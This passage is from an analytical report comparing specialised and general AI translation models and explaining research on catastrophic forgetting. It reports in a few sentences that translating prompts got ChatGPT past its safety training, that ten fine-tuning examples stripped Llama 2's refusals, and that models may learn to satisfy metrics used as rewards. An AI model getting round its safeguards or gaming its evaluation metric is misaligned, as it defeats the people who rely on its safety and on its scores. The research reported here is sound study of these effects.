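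Tower+ 72B translated about as well as Tower-v2, and its win rate in chat was 54.5%, compared with 4% for Tower-v2. It also scored higher than the official chat version of Qwen 2.5 72B on every measure in the table, although its lead on IFEval was equivalent to only about three of the test's 541 prompts.

Translation improved most in languages that the original models handled badly. For translations into German, Gemma 2 9B scored 89.7 and Tower+ 9B scored 92.9. For Icelandic, the scores were 40.8 and 79.2. This is why Tower+ 9B leads Gemma by much more in the last column than in the one before it.

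In the preprint, Rei and colleagues claimed to have reached a Pareto frontier between translation and general abilities. That is reasonable if only open models are compared. But GPT-4o beat Tower+ 72B at chat, tied with it on the seven languages and beat it by 1.5 points on all 24, so Tower+ was not on the frontier on those measures. Rei and colleagues dropped the phrase from the abstract of the version they published at the ACL conference in July 2026, along with a statement about rivalling frontier models. They kept the claim that their smaller models "often outperform" larger ones such as GPT-4o, although neither the 2B nor the 9B model beat GPT-4o on any measure in the preprint's main results.

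Tower+'s lead over general models at translation also depends on the metric. Some of the Tower+ researchers also developed XCOMET, and Tower+ training used related metrics to filter parallel text and choose preference pairs, which could have tilted the model towards translations that XCOMET scores highly. On MetricX, where lower is better, Gemma 2 27B scored 3.91 on the seven languages and 4.95 on all 24, slightly better than the 3.97 and 5.00 for Tower+ 72B. On chrF, which counts sequences of characters shared with a reference translation, Tower+ was ahead by 1.2 and 1.6 points. Tower+ may well be the better translator, but its 3.6-point lead on XCOMET across the 24 languages probably exaggerates the difference.

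The translation scores for Qwen 2.5 72B also need some caution because the preprint reports conflicting XCOMET results. The scores are 84.7 and 76.6 in the main results but 77.0 and 60.3 in the detailed results. The higher scores are more plausible, because Qwen also scores better than Gemma 2 9B on the seven languages under both MetricX and chrF.

### Translating and following instructions at once

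None of these tests shows whether a model can translate and follow instructions in the same answer, so Rei and colleagues created a benchmark that does, IF-MT. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the English texts and, for each one, two to four checkable rules for translating it into Chinese or Latin American Spanish.

In one example, someone recommends a fashion app that came out on 5/15/2023 and has saved them $120 on returns. The rules are to write dates as DD/MM/YYYY, leave web and email addresses unchanged, and convert each dollar to 18 pesos. A correct Spanish translation should contain 15/05/2023 and 2,160 pesos.

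Claude scored each translation from 1 to 6 for how well it followed the rules, ignoring translation quality, which a version of COMET scored separately. Rei and colleagues left Claude's own translations out of the results because Claude might have favoured them. They published two sets of scores, both labelled English to Chinese, but the numbers differ, so one set is presumably for Spanish. The table shows how well the models followed the rules in each set.

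| Model | Main results | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Tower+ 2B | 2.90 | 2.16 |
| Tower-v2 70B | 3.14 | 2.38 |
| Tower+ 9B | 4.85 | 4.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.07 | 4.06 |
| Tower+ 72B | 5.55 | 4.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.49 | 5.07 |
| GPT-4o | 5.81 | 5.50 |

Tower+ 72B followed rules far better than Tower-v2, but Rei and colleagues describe the other comparisons too favourably. The 2B model scored lower than Tower-v2 at following instructions on IF-MT in both sets, although they write that it did better. They also write that the 9B model outperforms Gemma 2 on the benchmark, but only its translations were as good or better, and it followed the rules slightly less well than Gemma 2 9B in both sets. The 72B model led every other open model in the main results, but Qwen was ahead in the appendix.

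These gaps are small, and some could be noise. Even so, Tower+ 9B beat Gemma 2 9B by 17 points on IFEval, which tests general instruction following, but showed no advantage at following rules while translating, the kind of request a translation customer is most likely to make.

ALMA-R and GemmaX scored between 1.5 and 1.7, although they were never given the rules. A translation can satisfy some rules by accident, for example by leaving an email address unchanged, so a score slightly above 1 doesn't show that a model can follow instructions.

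### What each stage contributed

To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, Rei and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2 9B with some stages missing. Continued pretraining raised XCOMET by 0.77 points on the seven high-resource languages and by 3.3 points on all the languages. It also consistently lowered the chat score, which the team accepted because translation was their priority.

Rei and colleagues suspect that continued pretraining disrupted the final phase of Google's pretraining of Gemma. In that phase, developers typically give the model carefully chosen data while gradually reducing how much each batch can change the weights. Starting again with different text may undo some of this work, particularly if the new text contains less maths and code. The training algorithm also keeps running averages that guide its updates, and restarting without them could do further harm. Rei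 and colleagues could not test these explanations because they did not know the details of how Google trained Gemma.

For a company that only needs languages such as German and Spanish, a gain of less than one point may not justify the most expensive stage of the recipe and a loss in chat performance. Rei and colleagues question whether future versions will need continued pretraining, since base models are becoming more multilingual. EuroHPC JU's *Tower-v3* describes a plan for a successor that emphasizes model merging and RL. It calls the new models "general-purpose" and does not mention translation in its stated aim.

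WPO was the only stage after SFT that clearly improved all three of translation, chat and instruction following, and the gains were substantial. This could be partly because its data covered all three, with translation pairs from linguists alongside answers to general requests.

RL raised the IFEval score but had no measurable effect on translation quality or chat. Rei and colleagues found that many requests in the Tülu 3 data made little sense. One was to translate a sentence about the European Parliament into Finnish, with the letter "i" appearing 36 times. The maths problems all began with the same three worked examples, which probably encouraged the model to rely on a particular prompt format.

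Removing the bad examples left less than half of the dataset. After RL on the cleaned data, the 9B model was worse than before RL, and only the 2B model improved. Rei and colleagues think the original gain came from overfitting to IFEval, because the Tülu 3 data imitates its style. The smaller dataset could also have contributed, and a comparison with a random sample of the original data of the same size would have helped separate the two explanations. Either way, the gain on IFEval is weak evidence that the model got better at following instructions in general.

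The ablations also leave out IF-MT. It is therefore unclear whether the checkable translation tasks improved the ability they were designed to teach.

The choice of base model made a lasting difference. Rei and colleagues put Gemma 2 9B and two Qwen 2.5 models, 7B and 14B, through continued pretraining and SFT. Even the 7B Qwen model was better than Gemma at chat, but the 14B one still translated less well than Gemma, especially into languages with less training text. The official chat versions of the 7B and 9B models differ in the same way, so training on 32 billion tokens of multilingual text had not removed each model's original strengths and weaknesses. This may also be why Tower+ 9B, which is based on Gemma, translated slightly better across 24 languages than a Qwen-based Tower+ model eight times its size.

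### Did Tower+ keep its general abilities or relearn them?

Tower+ shows that a model that translates very well can also do well at chat. It is weaker evidence that a model can specialise without forgetting, because the developers started from base models and taught them to chat from scratch. They used about a million general examples, many with answers generated by much larger models. One of those models, Qwen 2.5 72B, is also the baseline in M-ArenaHard.

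This could explain why Tower+ 9B scored 20 points higher at chat than Google's own version of Gemma 2 9B. Rei and colleagues had newer and stronger teacher models, and the same examples might have produced a better assistant without any translation data. A developer who wants to preserve an existing chat model's abilities and has no such collection of answers can learn less from the result.

Rei and colleagues do not report a comparison with a model trained from the same base with the same amount of computation, but only on general data, so it is impossible to tell how much general ability Tower+ 72B lost through its translation training. If such a model scored 60 on the chat test, the translation training would have lowered Tower+ 72B's score by about 5 points, but if it scored 54, the training would not have lowered the score at all.

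The improvement over Tower-v2 also has several possible causes. Rei and colleagues switched from Llama 3 to Qwen 2.5, partly because of Llama's licence. Qwen was stronger at general tasks but weaker in many languages, and they blame it for a small drop in translation scores, from 83.9 to 83.3, on the 15 languages that Tower-v2 covered. Qwen's strength at general tasks probably also explains some of the improvement in chat.

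But the change of base model cannot be the whole explanation. Tower+ 2B scored 6.3 on chat and 67.3 on IFEval, while the 70B Tower-v2 scored 4.0 and 51.2. Tower+ 9B did much better still. A 2B model should not beat a 70B model at general tasks unless its later training was considerably better, so the new recipe explains much of the improvement.

The chat scores come from Llama 3.3, which also helped to create the training data. It rated the SFT requests, supplied some of the answers and checked some of the translation preferences, so Tower+ may have learned a style that Llama rates highly. There is some evidence against a simple bias towards its own answers, because Llama gave them a win rate of only about 13% against Qwen's. Two stages of training also favoured answers that reward models rated highly, which could raise scores from another model more than it improves the answers for people.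 A blind comparison by human users would be a better test.

### Tests by other researchers

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) tested Tower+ on a wider range of multilingual work, with less favorable results. Tower+ 72B did worse than Gemma 3 12B, a newer general model from Google with a sixth of the parameters, on all three tasks where both had scores.

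One task used puzzles from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated phrases. Tower+ 72B averaged 13.4 points out of 100 and Gemma 16.5. Without Estonian and Persian, which Tower+ does not support, the averages are 13.8 and 16.3, so unsupported languages explain little of the gap. People also rated the models' summaries of customer reviews in several languages. Tower+ scored 5.41 out of 7 and Gemma 5.72, although Tower+ does not support two of the 12 languages.

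On translation, an average of automatic rankings put Gemma slightly ahead, at 6.05 compared with 7.00 for Tower+ (lower is better). This average is less informative about the languages Tower+ was built for, because 16 of the 31 language pairs in the full task are into languages it wasn't trained on, such as Thai, Greek or Maasai.

The smaller model, Tower+ 9B, wrote better summaries than Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B but solved fewer of the puzzles. Its training may have helped with multilingual writing more than with unfamiliar reasoning. Kocmi and colleagues tested neither of the starting models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 72B, so these results can't show whether the Tower+ recipe improved or damaged them. Gemma 3 had the advantage of being newer.

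The most worrying result for a chat assistant was in open-ended writing, where a typical request was for a news article about a new shopping complex. Kocmi and colleagues excluded Tower+ from the human ratings for this task, partly because of its "very high failure rates". Such a problem would be easy to miss on M-ArenaHard, which they criticise for its translated English prompts and its overly narrow focus on subjects such as coding and maths. The SFT data for Tower+ may have had a similar slant, because the developers discarded most requests that needed little reasoning.

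The choice of prompt could partly explain Tower+'s translation rank. In the translation task described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) gave every language model the same kind of generic prompt. They warn that this may disadvantage models such as Tower+ that expect particular translation instructions. This is a good reason not to read too much into the rank, but it is less of an excuse for a chat assistant, which has to handle whatever wording its users choose.

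## Do specialised translation models still beat general-purpose ones?

Specialised models did not beat the best general ones in human evaluations at the two most recent WMT competitions. In 2025, a general model, Google's Gemini 2.5, had the most wins. In 2026, Qwen-MT-Lumen, a specialised model with 14 billion parameters, scored about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A good specialised model can therefore match a leading general model's translation quality while fitting on one graphics card, but the evidence covers only the kinds of request it was trained for.

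### How general models caught up

General-purpose models were already competitive with specialised ones in 2024. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the specialised model Tower-v2 led the automatic ranking, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, won more language pairs in the human evaluation.

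Automatic and human rankings can disagree because automatic metrics tend to favour systems that produce several translations of each text and submit the one a similar metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns of this bias and defers to the human results.

For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues compared 60 translation systems. Human judges ranked Gemini 2.5 first and an OpenAI model second, with the specialised model Tower lower. Conventional online translation services also did worse than the large language models. Specialised systems still did well among small models. Tencent's Hunyuan was the best entry in the constrained track, which is for open-weight models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

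### TranslateGemma

In January 2026, Google released TranslateGemma, a family of translation models made from its general-purpose Gemma 3 models. Google tested each one against the model it came from, so the effect of specialisation is clearer than it would be in a comparison between unrelated models.

According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), most of the synthetic training data came from a larger general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each language pair, Google took a million passages and had Gemini translate each one twice, once by choosing the likeliest words and once with some randomness. It kept the passages where randomness improved the MetricX score most. Gemini then translated each of these 128 times, and Google kept the translation with the best MetricX score. Training on the best of 128 attempts could in principle make TranslateGemma better than Gemini usually is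 on its first attempt. Human translations covered many of the less widely used languages.

Google took 30% of the supervised fine-tuning examples from the general instruction data used to train Gemma 3, to keep the model from overfitting to translation.

The reinforcement learning stage combined five scores: MetricX, chrF (which measures character overlap), a model that marks errors as a human annotator would, a judge of whether the text sounds as if a native speaker wrote it, and a general reward model that covered reasoning and instruction following. The error-marking model and the naturalness judge score particular words, so a mistranslated word could lower the reward for that word without lowering it equally for the whole sentence.

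On WMT24++, which covers 55 language pairs, fine-tuning improved the 27B model's MetricX score from 4.04 to 3.09 and the 12B model's from 4.86 to 3.60, so the tuned 12B model beat the untuned 27B one. MetricX probably exaggerates these gains, because Google also used it to select training examples and as part of the reward. COMET scores, which Google did not use as a reward, also improved at every size, and the tuned 12B model again beat the untuned 27B one, by 83.5 to 83.1.

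Professional translators then marked errors in translations of WMT25 texts. The table shows weighted error scores, where lower is better.

| Language pair | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| English to German | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| English to Marathi | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| English to Korean | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| English to Swahili | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
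| Czech to Ukrainian | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| English to Chinese | 6.3 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| English to Serbian | 8.7 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Czech to German | 10.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Japanese to English | 13.4 | 15.7 | 11.6 |

In human evaluation, specialisation helped the 27B model in seven of the ten language pairs, made almost no difference in the two pairs into German, and made Japanese to English worse. Google traced the Japanese result to mistranslated names; other types of error became less common. The average error score across the ten pairs fell by 9%, whereas the MetricX score had improved by 23.5% on WMT24++. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the test sets differ, but the human results suggest a smaller benefit.

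They also contradict the claim that the tuned 12B model can replace the untuned 27B one. The 12B model did better into Italian and, by 0.1 points, into Marathi, and it tied in Swahili. It did worse in the other seven pairs, and its average error score was 23% higher. Anyone who chose the smaller model because of its automatic scores would have got worse translations for most of these languages.

Google also tested whether the models could still translate text in images, since the new training data contained no images. On 264 pictures, the 27B model's MetricX score improved from 2.03 to 1.58. The 12B model improved on MetricX but fell from 74.9 to 72.8 on COMET, and the 4B model barely changed on MetricX. These results suggest that the models could still read images. But the technical report includes no chat, coding or reasoning benchmarks, so it does not show whether the 30% of general data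 preserved those abilities.

### Qwen-MT-Lumen

Alibaba designed Lumen for WMT26, whose organisers had announced that the texts would come with instructions, such as using a glossary or a formal tone. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the four stages that turned the base model Qwen3-14B into a translator that follows such instructions.

The first stage was continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Wang and colleagues chose text to match the competition's subjects and its 23 translation directions, and added general instruction data. Most of the SFT examples were ordinary translation. A smaller share had extra requirements, and a larger Alibaba model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote and checked most of those requirements.

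Wang and colleagues then trained Lumen with preference optimisation. Lumen wrote eight translations of each text, and another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each from 0 to 100 for accuracy and grammar. The researchers paired the best translation with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, giving four pairs per text. Lumen wrote new translations during training, so the pairs reflected its current mistakes.

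These scores did not measure whether a translation followed the instructions, so the third stage, on-policy distillation, trained Lumen to match the word probabilities of Qwen3-32B-Instruct, a larger general model.

The last stage involved no training. Software separated the text in web pages and data files from the surrounding code, so that Lumen translated only the text. The software then checked the translations for problems such as missing lines, endless repetition or copied source text. A program repaired simple faults, and a separate 4B model rewrote the other failed translations.

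The table shows the scores on the WMT26 texts after each step, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Following instructions | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| After continued pretraining and SFT | 4.08 | 4.23 |
| After preference optimisation | 4.13 | 4.55 |
| After distillation | 4.38 | 4.67 |
| After checks and repairs | 4.49 | 4.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.49 | 4.70 |

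Lumen averages 4.60 across the two columns, compared with 4.63 for GPT-5.5 and 4.59 for Gemini. The rise from the base model's score means little, since a base model has not learned to answer requests. A comparison with Alibaba's chat version of Qwen3-14B would have shown more clearly what the translation training added.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave all these scores and also supplied the reward in the second stage, so Lumen may have learned to write translations that DeepSeek rates highly for qualities that people would not value. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did not have this advantage. The final repairs also helped only Lumen, whose average without them was just over 4.5.

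Lumen also did worse in some languages than its average suggests. It scored above 4.9 for following instructions in most translation directions, but only 3.77 from English into Estonian and just under 4 into Russian and Czech. Its translation quality was lowest in Northern Sámi, at 4.12. Wang and colleagues report no tests of chat, coding or general knowledge, so Lumen's results, like TranslateGemma's, don't show whether the model kept its general abilities.

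### The human results from WMT26

The official human evaluation provides a check on DeepSeek's scores. Annotators marked each error as minor or major and scored each passage from 0 to 100. The organisers published the annotations for 48 systems, and *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses them for 16 of the 23 directions.

Kanojia and colleagues compared their entry with six leading systems on the same passages. They report the gaps separately for two groups of passages, and the next table combines these into an approximate lead over GPT-5.5, in points out of 100.

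| System | Lead over GPT-5.5, all passages | Lead over GPT-5.5, speech |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| TRIVE | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Wayfinder | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Lumen | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| UvA-MT | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Lumen was therefore about level with Gemini 3.1 Pro overall and ahead of GPT-5.5, which placed eighth. This result is much better evidence than Lumen's own tests, because the people who scored the translations had no part in its training. Differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to rank the top four.

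Lumen's lead over GPT-5.5 came from written text, and it did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on speech. The speech passages were automatic transcripts of videos, with recognition errors, and annotators judged the translations against the original video. Speech made up about a fifth of the passages that annotators scored for Kanojia and colleagues' entry but two-thirds of the documents, so counting every document equally would shrink Lumen's lead.

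Some of the other leading systems did more work when translating. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists Wayfinder as an "agentic ensemble-and-postcheck system" and TRIVE as a "verified translation agent". *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes how UvA-MT, from the University of Amsterdam, used large language models to write and revise a pool of translations, then had models compare them in pairs and vote. This approach needs no specialised model, but it multiplies the computation needed for each translation. Comparing every pair in a pool of eight candidates takes 28 judgements.

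*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that FACET, an automatic judge, consistently ranked Lumen, Wayfinder and GPT-5.5 near the top. It ranked small general models nearer Lumen's size, including the 20B GPT OSS and the 9B Qwen 3.5, near the bottom. FACET is not a reliable guide to small differences. It placed translations that people had written from scratch in the middle, whereas human annotators ranked them first. But the gap between Lumen and the small general models is wide enough to suggest that specialisation makes a large difference at that size.

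Teams had to submit their WMT26 translations by 2 July 2026, so the results exclude later general models, which may translate better than the specialists. New specialists have also appeared since, including *Hy-MT3* (2026), a family of multilingual translation models from November. Specialised models may remain competitive for longer than their size suggests, because developers can use each new general model to write training data or judge translations. TranslateGemma learned from Gemini in this way, and Lumen learned from DeepSeek and larger Qwen models.

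### How the added instructions affected the comparison

WMT (2026) told participants that failing to follow an instruction would count as a translation error. Instructions could ask for formal or informal language, supply a glossary, require valid output in a format such as HTML, or ask the translator to preserve an emotional style, such as the stretched spelling in "yuhuuuuuu". A specialised model that translated accurately but ignored these instructions would therefore lose points.

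Lumen shows that a specialised model can handle the new rules if its developers prepare for them. All four kinds of instruction appeared in its training data, so its result is less informative about requests that WMT did not announce, such as shortening a translation to fit a caption.

Two other specialists, TranslateGemma 27B and HY-MT1.5 7B, did much worse, although not in a direct test. Kanojia and colleagues' entry had seven models translate each document, then selected one translation, relying mainly on MetricX. Annotators gave the selected translations average scores of 79.0 for GPT-5.5, 80.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 54.1 for TranslateGemma and 52.8 for HY-MT1.5.

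The difference in documents does not explain the gap, because Gemini's official entry scored almost the same on the passages where Kanojia and colleagues had used a leading general model (82.8) as on those where they had used an open model (82.5). Speech does not account for all of the gap either. The passages translated by open models scored 25.5 points below Gemini's official entry on speech and about 12.6 points below it on the other passages.

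Missing instructions are a likely cause. Kanojia and colleagues gave the general models WMT's full instructions but ran the two specialists with their developers' prompts. TranslateGemma's standard prompt has places for the languages and the text but none for a glossary or a request about tone, so the model probably never received the instructions. Tower+ 9B and two general open models, Aya and EuroLLM, did receive them, and their selected translations averaged between 62.6 and 67.1. Those scores are better than the two specialists' but far below those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini, so missing instructions probably explain only part of the gap. The averages also come from different sets of documents, some containing only a few dozen.

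The selection method could have made TranslateGemma look worse than it is. TranslateGemma had the best average MetricX score of the seven models (4.63, compared with 5.06 for GPT-5.5, where lower is better), perhaps because a version of MetricX was one of the rewards used to train it. Selecting the translations with the best MetricX scores may therefore pick out those where TranslateGemma had learned to score well on the metric rather than serve the reader. A fairer test would use all of TranslateGemma's translations, with the instructions in the prompt.

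These metrics are also a weak guide for choosing between good translators. When Kanojia and colleagues checked them against human judgements from WMT25, MetricX picked the better of two translations 58% of the time and XCOMET 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Before they added a language check, their system also chose 145 documents in the wrong language, often fluent Russian instead of Kazakh. A buyer who relies on automatic scores could miss such errors.

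### Size, running cost and coverage

At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 12B model needs about 24 gigabytes of memory and a 27B model about 54. The Hugging Face model card for *Lumen* lists 14.8 billion parameters and a file of about 29.5 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre graphics card. The computation needed for each word also grows roughly in proportion to size, so Lumen needs about a fifth as much as a 72B model of the same type. OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models cannot be compared in this way.

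Whether a small model saves money depends on how much there is to translate. Renting a graphics card costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while the provider of a general model usually charges by the token. If the card costs *F* dollars a month and the provider charges *p* dollars per million tokens, the two options cost the same at a monthly volume of

$$V = \frac{F}{p} \text{ million tokens}$$

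Suppose, with invented prices, that the card costs $1,500 a month and the provider charges $10 per million tokens. The two options then cost the same at 150 million tokens a month. When Kanojia and colleagues used GPT-5.5 with WMT's standard prompt, 3,277 documents took 3.13 million tokens, including prompts and reasoning, an average of about 955 per document. At that rate, the specialised model becomes cheaper above roughly 157,000 documents a month, if one card can handle them all. Staff time to maintain the system would raise the threshold.

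Elaborate prompts make the general model more expensive. Asking GPT-5.5 to analyse each text before translating increased its token use by 65% and slightly improved its MetricX score. Adding five worked examples raised token use to more than three times the original without improving the score further.

Specialised translation models vary widely in the languages they cover. Qwen (2025) says that its commercial translation model, Qwen-MT, supports 92 languages, spoken by over 95% of the world's population. Google tested TranslateGemma on 55 language pairs and trained it on many more. Lumen covers 23 translation directions, none into English. It may be able to translate a German notice into English, because its Qwen3 base model was trained on both languages, but neither Alibaba's tests nor the WMT26 results measure how well it does this.

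Specialised translation models also have more difficulty with long documents and with requests that combine translation with other tasks. Lumen's model card gives a context length of 4,096 tokens, which has to hold the instructions, the source text and the translation. Lumen's software splits long plain texts into chunks and translates them separately, which could make terms less consistent. A general model, or a combined one such as Tower+, can also answer a question about a contract after translating it, or explain why it chose a particular word.

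A small specialised model is most attractive for translating a large, steady stream of similar texts in languages where people have checked its translations. An online shop might use one to translate product descriptions into German and Korean every day, for example. A hospital may also prefer one because it can run the model on its own computers and avoid sending patients' letters to another company. For a few hundred varied documents a month, a general model will usually be cheaper and handle unusual instructions better.

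Anyone choosing between a specialised translation model and a general-purpose one should test both on their own texts. Public benchmarks are becoming less useful for this choice. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a low-cost translation model from Cohere, calls WMT24++ mostly "solved" by the best systems and much easier than the WMT26 test. Cohere evaluated its model on WMT26 texts released after the model was finished, which is a better guide to unfamiliar work than a test that shaped the training data. A company can do something similar by setting aside a few hundred recent documents, along with its real glossaries and formatting rules, and asking translators to compare the results without knowing which model produced them.

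## Is a lost ability erased, or can it be recovered?

When a fine-tuned model fails at something it used to do, the new training may have overwritten the weights that held the ability, or the model may still have the ability but no longer apply it to the prompt. An erased ability has to be taught again, which takes data and computation, but a hidden one might return with a different prompt or a small change to the weights.

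### Inferring the wrong task

For language models, the second explanation goes back to Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They argue that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the new data. A formula from Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, simplified here to a sum, expresses the idea:

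$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta, x)\,P(\theta \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer and θ is a possible task. P(θ|*x*) is the weight the model gives to each task given the prompt, and P(*y*|θ,*x*) is the probability of the answer if the model carries out that task. Overwriting an ability would change P(*y*|θ,*x*), but Kotha and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly changes P(θ|*x*).

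Suppose someone asks a chat model "Wie viele Tage hat der Mai?" (How many days does May have?). The model answers the question 98% of the time, and 95% of those answers are right, so its chance of a correct answer is about 93%. After fine-tuning on translation, it answers only 20% of the time and usually translates the question into English instead. Its chance of a correct answer falls to 19%, even though it is still right 95% of the time when it answers. Something similar may explain why models fine-tuned on meal descriptions estimated the carbohydrates in "Hello, world!".

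If this account is right, a prompt unlike the fine-tuning data should bring the ability back. Most fine-tuning data is in English, so Kotha and colleagues translated their prompts into other languages. This recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which instruction tuning had reduced, and some of the reasoning that models had lost when fine-tuned on code. It also led ChatGPT to give harmful answers that safety training had suppressed. Translating a prompt doesn't change the weights, so training had not erased whatever came back. Failing to recover an ability this way is much weaker evidence that it was erased, because the model may simply be worse at the other language.

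### Instruction vectors

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, tested whether a model knows a fact separately from whether it can follow an instruction about it. Completing "The capital city of Japan is" requires only the knowledge. Choosing the number next to "Tokyo" in a list of four cities also requires following an instruction. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on six tasks in turn, including summarising meetings and writing code, and then tested it on general questions in both forms. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points on the instruction form but rose by 1.9 points on the knowledge form.

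They also looked for the internal activity that represents an instruction. First they gave the model worked examples with the answers shuffled, which usually made it answer wrongly. Then they took one attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, and replaced its output with its average output on correct examples. If the right answer became more likely, the head was probably carrying information about the task. They added up the average outputs of the ten most influential heads and called the sum the "instruction vector".

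Adding such a vector to the model's internal state can have much the same effect as putting examples in the prompt. In one test on commonsense questions, adding one raised accuracy from 24% to 68%. Removing one from a model that was doing well cut accuracy from 52% to zero.

In the 2025 follow-up, several of the same researchers used these vectors to reverse forgetting. They took the vector for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, from the original model and added it to fine-tuned models, which raised scores by an average of 7.3 points in one set of tests. In another test, they subtracted the vector for the task a model had just learned, and the model's HellaSwag score rose from 39.5 to 49.1. The researchers tried each edit at five layers and reported the best result, which probably exaggerates the gains. Even so, the gain from subtraction is good evidence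 that some of the ability had survived, because the subtracted vector came from the fine-tuned model and contained no information about HellaSwag.

They also found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt made the fine-tuned model do worse. This is harder to explain, because examples should help a model that has trouble telling which task a prompt calls for. After fine-tuning on a series of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B Chat's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples. With five examples in the prompt, it fell from 59.0 to 24.2, about what guessing among four options would give. Adding examples also lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy in the 2024 experiments, by 14.7 points on average.

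The researchers suggest that fine-tuning also distorts how the model infers a task from examples. That may be right, but it makes the account harder to disprove, because a clear prompt could then fail even though the ability survives. The prompt could also fail if fine-tuning had partly erased the ability to learn from examples.

### Spurious forgetting

Researchers cannot easily establish exactly what a model trained on web text knew before fine-tuning. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this by inventing people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and company city. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about the same people. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions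 dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the facts had survived by taking copies of the model from different points in training, retraining each one briefly on half of the original questions, and testing it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly all of the test questions right, and a copy from the end of training got 96% right. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers to the test questions. It must have restored the model's ability to use facts it still held. Zheng and colleagues call this temporary loss "spurious forgetting".

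One explanation is that the loss comes from changes in the model's bottom layers during the first steps of training on data about new people. Keeping these layers fixed during that training raised final accuracy on the original questions from 11% to 44%. This supports the explanation, but most of the loss remains. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that the disruption mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and that retraining only the output layers can reverse it.

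Zheng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient reduced its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to zero. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original safety training had survived, because refusing is a simple behaviour that ten examples might teach from scratch, and a model could also get a high score by refusing everything.

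### Hidden first, then eroded

The most detailed later test is in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), which found that the same training run can both hide and erase facts. The researchers also used invented people, and they divided the possible answers into two lists. Answers for group A came from the first list, and answers for group B came from the second. After the model had learned both groups, the researchers fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second list.

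Accuracy on group A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about group A, so the recovery must have come from information the model still held.

The collapse happens because the new answers all come from the second list. Early in training, the model improves fastest by making every answer on that list more likely for every person. Suppose that for someone in group A, the model gives Boston a score of 5, Denver 3 and Leeds 2, and that only Leeds is on the second list. If training adds 4 points to everything on that list, Leeds has the highest score, 6. But Boston still scores higher than Denver, so the model has kept the information that distinguishes this person from others in group A.

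Palit and colleagues divide the change in the scores for each old fact *a* into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here *z* stands for the scores after *t* steps, *c* is the average change across old facts of the same kind, such as hometowns, and *v* is the remaining change for each particular fact. Subtracting *c* removed the collapse entirely, but it could not repair a slow decline caused by *v*, as if Denver's score had gradually risen past Boston's.

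Continued training partly reverses the shared change because of normalisation, which keeps the model's internal state at a fixed overall size. A large shared component therefore leaves less room for whatever distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shared component makes them harder to tell apart, so training shrinks it, and the model can again recall many of the old facts.

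The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a small open model pretrained on ordinary text. When they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, its recall of previously learned facts collapsed and recovered in the same way. When they fine-tuned it on real products and their manufacturers, that recall never recovered. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shared change probably stayed useful and training did not reverse it.

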